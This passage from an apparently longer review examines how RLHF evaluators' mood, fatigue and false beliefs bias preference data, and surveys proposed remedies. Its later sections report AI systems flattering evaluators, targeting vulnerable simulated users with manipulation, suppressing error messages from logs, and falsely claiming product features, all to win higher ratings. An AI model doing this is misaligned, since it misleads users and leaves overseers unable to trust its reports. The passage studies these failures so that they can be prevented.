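The chatbot then trains on those scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, for an ideally trained chatbot, the shift multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. A chatbot that would have given the two answers equally often then gives the favoured one 77% of the time.

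A weak penalty also magnifies real differences between answers. If evaluators in a normal state had put one answer ahead by 0.5 points, its odds would go up by a factor of about 150, and a bias of 0.12 in the other direction would not reverse that lead. The bias matters mostly for answers that are otherwise nearly tied. It could still change a chatbot's style noticeably if it favours the same kind of answer in thousands of close cases.

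All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF evaluators. In their quiz experiment, Heerema and colleagues found a 5-point (0.05) difference between good-mood and bad-mood stretches, a third of the 0.15 shift assumed here. A shift of 0.05 in 20% of the judgements would add 0.04 to the score difference and multiply the odds by 1.5.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their paper as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Their evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful text, who have reported constant exposure to violent material, high quotas and little support. The same workers may also compare chatbot answers and bring the strain with them, in which case their judgements should depend on their earlier assignments. Alternatively, the strain may come from comparisons that involve prompts about abuse or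 suicide. Judgements should then drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

### Predictions, rival explanations and an audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained evaluators favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and wait a long time before suggesting practical help. They make five predictions:

- Evaluators' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen.
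- Chatbots show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on factual questions.
- Chatbots trained with different evaluators under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected chatbots offer more validation relative to practical redirection.
- On borderline prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, affected chatbots lean towards supportive conversation over a standard refusal.

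Only the first prediction concerns evaluators directly, and testing it requires data that AI companies keep private. The other four concern chatbots, and what they predict could have several other explanations. A company may have designed its chatbot to be emotionally engaging. Features such as a voice may make it seem warmer, and users may project feelings onto it. Hidden instructions and later training also change its tone.

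The second prediction is a weak test for another reason. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare it with a simple alternative in which training makes a chatbot equally warm on every topic. But well-rested evaluators would probably also want more comfort for a grieving user than for someone asking about a train timetable, so we would expect warmth to differ between topics even if evaluators were not under strain.

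Their proposed audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. Each chatbot answers every prompt at least five times, and software measures the style. One measure compares the number of validating sentences *V* with the number of redirecting sentences *R*:

$$\frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

An answer with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5.

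A planned pilot would apply this to three successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available language model. It would test whether the measures are reliable and whether they vary with the topic. The researchers say it can't show that evaluators' states caused any difference. Its connection to human strain is especially weak because GPT-4o, an AI system, rated the newly generated comparisons used in the model's preference training.

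Developers could test the hypothesis much more directly by checking their own records for preferences that drift within sessions, or change for many evaluators at once, after accounting for the topic, the chatbot version and any new instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that finding stable preferences in such a check would count against the hypothesis. The usual check on a reward model compares its predictions with human judgements held back from training. This would not reveal the bias if those judgements came from the same strained workforce, because they would contain it too.

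### Recording the state and choosing evaluators

A developer who knew each evaluator's state could give it to the reward model as an input. In the medicine example, the reward model would learn one score difference for rested evaluators and another for tired ones, and the developer would train the chatbot on the scores for rested evaluators. Preference datasets often include the time of each judgement, but they less reliably identify the evaluator and rarely record breaks, workload or the material the evaluator saw earlier. The experiment by Wiehler and colleagues suggests that asking people how tired they are may not make up for this missing information.

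Another option is to choose who judges each item based on the evaluators' states. The master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested this in a simulation where a learning algorithm repeatedly selects an item it can't classify confidently and one person labels it. A selection rule ranked the available people by their past accuracy and their current mood and fatigue. The labelling tasks covered wine quality, breast cancer, survival on the Titanic, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

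Mortágua also simulated the evaluators, in three teams of 30. Each simulated person had a mood on a ten-point scale, and every point above or below their own average changed their accuracy by 6%. Fatigue lowered accuracy by 2% after 50 labels and by another 2% after every further 20. A second set of runs used 4% instead. Mortágua based the mood effect loosely on productivity research and found no measurements on which to base the fatigue effect. Each run covered two working days and up to 1,224 labels.

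| Assumed loss per fatigue step | Gain in correct labels | Gain in the trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36.78% | 2.49% |
| 4% | 42.34% | 3.65% |

The gains are relative to a rule that uses only past accuracy. They show little about real people, because the selection rule was given everyone's exact mood and workload and used the same effects that were built into the simulation. Mortágua acknowledges that better results were expected for this reason.

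Part of the gain probably comes from spreading out the work, since a rule based only on past accuracy keeps choosing the same few people. Someone who labelled all 204 items in one of the simulated periods would pass eight fatigue steps and lose about 16 points of accuracy. Limiting the number of labels per person might produce much of the same improvement without measuring anyone's mood.

The thesis suggests pupil size and heart rate as more objective measures for future work, and notes that a team might track only mood to avoid the cost of measuring fatigue. However, all its tasks have right answers. When collecting preferences, choosing only cheerful evaluators would limit the dataset to the preferences of people in a good mood, which aren't necessarily more accurate.

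### Evaluators whose accuracy changes over time

Developers can also try to infer from the labels whether an evaluator's reliability has changed. Mortágua cites a probabilistic framework by Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider for learning from people whose accuracy varies over time. Models of this general kind treat accuracy as a hidden quantity that can drift, and estimate it from how often a person agrees with others.

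Suppose two colleagues are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right with probability

$$\frac{0.8\times0.8}{0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2}\approx 0.94$$

An evaluator who used to agree with such pairs and now often disagrees has probably become less accurate, so the developer can give their recent labels less weight.

Judging evaluators' reliability by how often they agree with one another fails when they share a state. If a whole team is tired and favours short answers, its members will agree, and a rested newcomer will look unreliable. Test questions with known answers avoid this problem, although they can still miss a change in taste.

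### Brain signals as feedback

Some researchers want to read a person's reaction from the brain instead of asking for a judgement. When someone notices a mistake, their brain produces an *error-related potential*, a voltage change visible in EEG recordings. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this signal occurs automatically, so a robot could receive feedback without anyone interrupting the task. The idea goes back at least to *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020).

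*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used these error-related signals to adjust the rewards of a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster than with a sparse reward alone, but its final success rate depended on the weight given to the brain signals. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), a practical obstacle is that many earlier systems needed calibration for each user or had to keep adapting during use.

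Another method, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), uses a headband that shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. It tolerates movement better than EEG but is slow. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recorded 25 people aged 19 to 27 as they watched or controlled a simulated robot, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They then trained classifiers to estimate from the recordings how well the AI system or person in control was performing.

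The classifiers' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three. Guessing would give roughly 50% and 33% if the levels were equally common. Calibrating the classifiers with a small amount of data from the person being assessed raised the scores by 17% and 41%, respectively.

In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and put it down elsewhere. They tried three ways of using the decoded signal. Adding it to the robot's estimates of the long-term value of its actions improved learning most. Using it to decide which past experiences to replay helped modestly, and adding it to the reward made little or no difference. The improvement shrank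 when they deliberately corrupted the signal, so it depended on the information in that signal. The signal helped only when they introduced it early in training.

The main limitation for modelling evaluators is that the classifiers were trained on labels describing how close each action was to that of an already well-trained robot, not what the participant thought of it. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ. For example, the labels treat a participant who would have preferred a slower, gentler movement as agreeing with the well-trained robot.

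Brain signals also depend on the evaluator's internal state. A tired person may notice fewer mistakes, and their brain will then produce fewer error signals. The fNIRS signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds, and someone reading 240 words a minute covers 20 to 28 words in that time, so it would be hard to tell which sentence caused a reaction. But fNIRS can track lasting conditions such as mental workload and attention, so for a preference dataset it may be more useful as a measure of the evaluator's state than as a replacement for their judgement. The two fNIRS studies did not test this use.

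The equipment adds cost, and the recordings raise privacy concerns. The fNIRS team published its data without names and let participants refuse to have their recordings released. Paid evaluators may find it harder to refuse an employer than volunteers do to refuse a researcher, and an employer could use recordings of evaluators' attention to discipline them.

### Training people to judge by a rule

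Most of these remedies try to account for how people already judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people judge the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. If evaluators follow a clear rule, their mood may have less effect on what they pay attention to.

Participants compared short routes in a delivery game, where a vehicle lost 1 point per move, gained 1 per coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. One rule was to prefer the route with the higher sum of rewards, and the other was to prefer the route with better decisions, meaning the one that gave up less of the best achievable total. Suppose one route collects two coins in three moves directly away from the goal, and another makes three moves towards it. The first has the higher sum, −1 against −3. But it ends six moves further from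 the goal, so the vehicle finishes with 4 points fewer overall, and the second route shows better decisions.

The researchers showed some people the relevant number for each route, trained others to work it out, and for others changed only the question, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The next table compares each group with a control group.

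| Intervention | Rule | People (treated/control) | Judgements moved towards the rule? | Learned reward improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Sum of rewards | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Better decisions | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Sum of rewards | 10/10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Better decisions | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Sum of rewards | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
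| Training, then a new game | Better decisions | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Sum of rewards | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Better decisions | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

In practice, developers can't show evaluators the numbers, because a developer who could calculate them wouldn't need evaluators. They can train evaluators instead, and training had clear effects even in groups of ten. However, closer agreement with a rule did not always lead to a better learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the one clear failure to the sum-of-rewards rule, which can leave the true rewards undetermined.

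After moving to a different game, people who had learned the harder rule, which was to prefer better decisions, followed it no more closely than the control group. They also reported more trouble focusing than people who had learned the simpler rule. The researchers suspect that learning both the rule and a second game had tired them, but there was also less room for improvement because the control group already judged largely by the quality of decisions. Training meant to make judgements more consistent may therefore tire evaluators before they start work.

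The experiments didn't measure how judgements changed with mood or over a long session, so we don't know whether a learned rule makes people less sensitive to their own state. They also used simple games whose scoring participants had learned beforehand, whereas evaluators of chatbot answers have no such scoring to learn.

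## When the AI system can raise its score by changing the evaluator's state

A chatbot's answers can put evaluators in a good mood. In a model where the chatbot's behaviour changes the evaluator's state and that state changes the reward, the chatbot can also earn reward by changing the state. Tired evaluators can bias a preference dataset too, but the chatbot's answers didn't make them tired.

### A small case of flattery

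Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a business plan. One answer correctly points out that the plan will lose money. The other calls the plan brilliant and gets the sums wrong. A reader in a neutral mood gives the correct answer a score of 0.6. The flattering answer gets 0.5 for its content, because the reader doesn't notice all the mistakes, and another 0.2 because the praise has put the reader in a good mood. Its total is 0.7, so the optimal policy is to give the flattering answer.

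This follows from the objective of a PORMDP, which counts the reward in whatever state the answer has produced. An ordinary reward model fitted to the same scores would also score the flattering answer higher, so leaving the hidden state out of the model doesn't remove the problem. Including it at least lets the developer calculate what the flattering answer would have earned in a neutral mood (0.5) and train on that number instead.

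The incentive grows if the mood lasts. Suppose the effect of the praise is multiplied by 0.6 with each further answer, which is close to the average forgetting factor that Rutledge and colleagues found in their gambling experiment. Over a long conversation, the praise adds 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.072 + ..., or about 0.5 in total. A flattering answer whose content earned only 0.2 would still beat the correct one.

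*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested whether language models learn such strategies. Models trained on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who read 50 random conversations would expect to find about one with a vulnerable user. The experiment shows that models can learn such a strategy through training, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how many real people would be vulnerable.

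### Value or distortion?

Whether a developer should subtract the 0.2 depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a ghost story wants to be frightened, so a reward model should count the fear. The owner of the business plan wanted to know whether the plan would work. Their good mood made a bad answer look better, so most people would call the mood's effect a distortion.

There are still reasons to count the mood. The user does feel better, and a developer who treats that pleasure as worthless is being paternalistic. Some chatbots, such as those used for therapy or teaching, are also meant to change how people feel or think. But the user would probably object if they knew how the praise had affected their rating, and they will have to deal with the mistake after the good mood has gone. Both concerns may apply to the same answer, since praise can be pleasant and also make a reader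 less critical. The developer would then want to keep part of the 0.2 and subtract the rest.

The ratings don't show how much of the pleasure's effect should count. A user who values the pleasure and a user whom it has misled can both give a rating of 0.7. This problem is harder than the earlier one of telling an evaluator's memory from a feature of the task, because even if we knew everything that caused the rating, we would still have to decide whether the cause should count.

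Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with two stories. In the first, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but if he does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. In the second, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is energised she is glad of it, and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Both stories have the same rewards:

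| Person's state | System does nothing | System exerts influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Bob unconvinced, Diana tired) | 10 | −100 |
| Changed (Bob convinced, Diana energised) | −100 | 100 |

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards must treat them alike.

The table arguably leaves out relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that the ambiguity comes partly from an incomplete description, but doubt that developers could ever elicit everything relevant from people and express it as rewards. Their doubt seems right for a general chatbot, which has to handle many kinds of influence. For a narrow product, a developer may be able to decide in advance when the reader's mood should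 count, for instance for bedtime stories but not for tax advice.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues call their formal model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It adds a *cognitive state* θ to an ordinary decision process. This covers anything in the person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both the situation and the person:

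$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, which can score every step of a trajectory, including steps the person went through in a different state. The reward function Bob had before his conversion can therefore score what the system does to him afterwards. A PORMDP scores each step only with the reward function of the evaluator's state at that step.

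Carroll and colleagues call that choice the *real-time reward* objective. If the system influences Bob at each of *H* steps, it receives −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. If it leaves him alone, it receives 10 per step. Over two steps, influencing him yields 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three, the totals are 100 and 30, so the optimal policy influences him.

They compare this objective with seven others:

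| Objective | Whose standards apply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's state at each step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person's state at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's state at the start | Can keep people as they are, even if they would have changed their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The states the person would have gone through without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
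| Constrained real-time reward | The person's state at each step, but the system may not alter how that state develops | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's current state, one step ahead | Can reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state chosen as the correct one | Someone has to know which state is correct |
| ParetoUD | All the states the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

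According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF for chatbots resembles the final-reward objective, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. They suggest this may help explain why chatbots learn to flatter.

Using the person's initial standards is a possible remedy, but it can fail in two ways. First, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him again if he recovers. Second, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become one, and continues to do so after he comes to hate it, because his earlier self would have approved.

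Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about people with two possible cognitive states, where the system can cause a permanent change from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system optimising the real-time objective has an incentive to cause the change once its horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost while influencing someone is limited, while the gain recurs at every later step. A short horizon can remove this incentive, but the system then doesn't account for harms that develop slowly. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

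ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. It allows a policy only if the person would judge it at least as good as the system doing nothing, in every cognitive state they could reach. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be made better by the person's judgment in one state without making it worse by their judgment in another. Bob's judgments in his two states conflict so strongly that the system has to leave him alone. It has to leave Diana alone too, which shows the drawback of this caution.

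The flattery example is easier than either. If a good mood adds 0.2 to any answer's score, the correct answer leads by 0.6 to 0.5 in a neutral mood and by 0.8 to 0.7 in a good one. Because the correct answer scores higher in both moods, ParetoUD and the initial-reward objective choose it. The real-time and final objectives still choose flattery, because they compare a flattering answer read in a good mood with a correct answer read in a neutral one. In cases like this, the developer only has to use the same mood to judge both answers, and either mood will do. The difficult cases are those where mood changes which answer the person prefers, as may have happened in the quiz experiments, when mood altered people's willingness to take risks.

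Carroll and colleagues show by example that each of the eight objectives fails in at least one case, but they don't prove that every possible objective must fail. Their examples are simple and use no real human data. However, they assume that the developer already knows the person's reward function in every cognitive state and how those states change. A real developer would have to learn this from feedback, so the practical problem is harder than the one they analyse.

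### When the hidden state is a false belief

Beliefs are among the cognitive states in a DR-MDP, and it is usually easier to tell value from distortion with beliefs than with other states. An evaluator who wrongly thinks that a program works would want to know that it doesn't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses this case. In its model, the evaluator's values are fixed and no mood carries over, but the evaluator sees only part of what the AI system does and has to guess the rest.

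Let *s* be everything that happened, $O(s)$ the part that the evaluator saw, and $G(s)$ the true value of what happened. The evaluator considers various possible sequences of events $s'$ and gives each a probability $B(s'\mid O(s))$. Standard RLHF treats the resulting judgement as if it were about the real events, and so learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

With unlimited comparisons, the trained policy maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of *J*, the average true value. It learns to produce whatever looks best to the evaluator.

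One of the paper's examples is an AI system that has to install CUDA, software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log, and the system can keep error messages out of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the system hid an error and that it never tried, so the evaluator values the outcome at −3, the average of −6 and 0.

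| Policy | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Don't try | 0 | −3 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors unless the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden error above 5/6 (about 83%) when the log shows no error message. In the paper's simulations, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

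The general result uses two kinds of error. $E^+$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates what a policy achieves, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it, so

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-$$

Suppose the policy that RLHF produces doesn't maximize $J$, and the truly optimal policy doesn't maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$. The RLHF policy then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly optimal one, so it must have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both. The paper calls the first case *deceptive inflation*, because the policy looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. The second case is *overjustification*, where the policy gives up real value to correct an underestimate.

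Overjustification can happen when evaluators are too suspicious. In a second example, the system installs NumPy, a Python package, and by default the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. An evaluator who takes this to mean that the system skipped the installation will give it a low rating. The system then learns to print a long log to prove that the package is installed, although the evaluator would rather not read it. Telling evaluators to be more sceptical could therefore lead the system to hide fewer errors but print tedious logs.

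### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them by looking for values that, together with those beliefs, explain the ratings. The researchers tried this in four simulated versions of the two examples. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four, while training that took the beliefs into account found the best policy in three.

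In the fourth case, the feedback fitted several sets of values, and training selected one that still led the system to hide errors. This ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. For example, when CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the system suppressed error messages, so ratings alone can't show how the evaluator would value the two cases separately. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted an ambiguity there too. Where there is no ambiguity, they prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

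Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer, so specifying these beliefs in practice would be hopeless. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of a limited number of features. The evaluator's rating of an observation *o* is then

$$G_{\mathcal{O}}(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon(o)(\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

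Here $\epsilon(o)(\omega)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes that feature ω is present, and $R(\omega)$ is how much they like it. The true value has the same form but uses the features that are actually present.

In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and some evaluators approved when the hand was only in front of it. A standard reward model trained on that approval learns to reward holding the hand in front of the ball. If the developer knows that these evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is instead evidence that grasping is good, and holding the hand in front of the ball gets no reward.

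Lang and Forré prove that the correct values can be recovered if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations cover enough combinations of features. The model of those beliefs doesn't have to be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical. Their framework also keeps $R(\omega)$ fixed, so it can represent a user who wrongly believes that a business plan is sound, but not one whose good mood has changed what they care about.

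### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to collect ratings after evaluators have learned the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *foresight* feedback, which depends on the evaluator's prediction of the outcome, from *hindsight* feedback, which the evaluator gives after learning it. Liang, Hu and colleagues model the prediction as depending on an internal state that the conversation can influence. They treat this state mainly as a belief, but note that it could also include emotion or attention.

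Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the method simulates them. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, an AI model simulates the result, and the evaluator judges the chatbot only after that. The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so that the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying. The simulation may still contain mistakes.

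Liang and colleagues mainly tested this on a shopping assistant. It could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price, if it met the customer's requirement, and −1 if it didn't. Buying nothing scored 0. Another AI model played the customers and evaluators during training.

When trained on immediate feedback, one chatbot reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true value to customers fell to −0.71. It had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Training on simulated hindsight gave a satisfaction rating of 0.41 and a true value of 0.18. The true value was still 0.12 when the researchers simulated outcomes with the small model they were training instead of a much larger one.

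They then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought, so a developer who collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious harm, and that hindsight helps when the outcome is easy to check. However, the training feedback came from an AI model, so the study tested people's experience of the finished chatbots, not whether human evaluators would give better training data after seeing simulated outcomes.

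Many outcomes are harder to simulate than whether a television has the right resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. They prove that the maximum error from stopping a simulation early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but a short simulation may not be enough. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a maximum total reward of 10.

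Hindsight feedback also relies on people's standards staying the same. In the shopping study, the researchers gave each participant a requirement at the start, and the chatbot couldn't change it. But feedback after the event resembles the final-reward objective that Carroll and colleagues criticise, and a converted Bob would approve of his conversion in hindsight. Simulated consequences would probably expose the flattering answer about the business plan, because the business would lose money. They would help much less if someone showed the chatbot a bad poem, enjoyed the praise and never showed the poem to anyone else.
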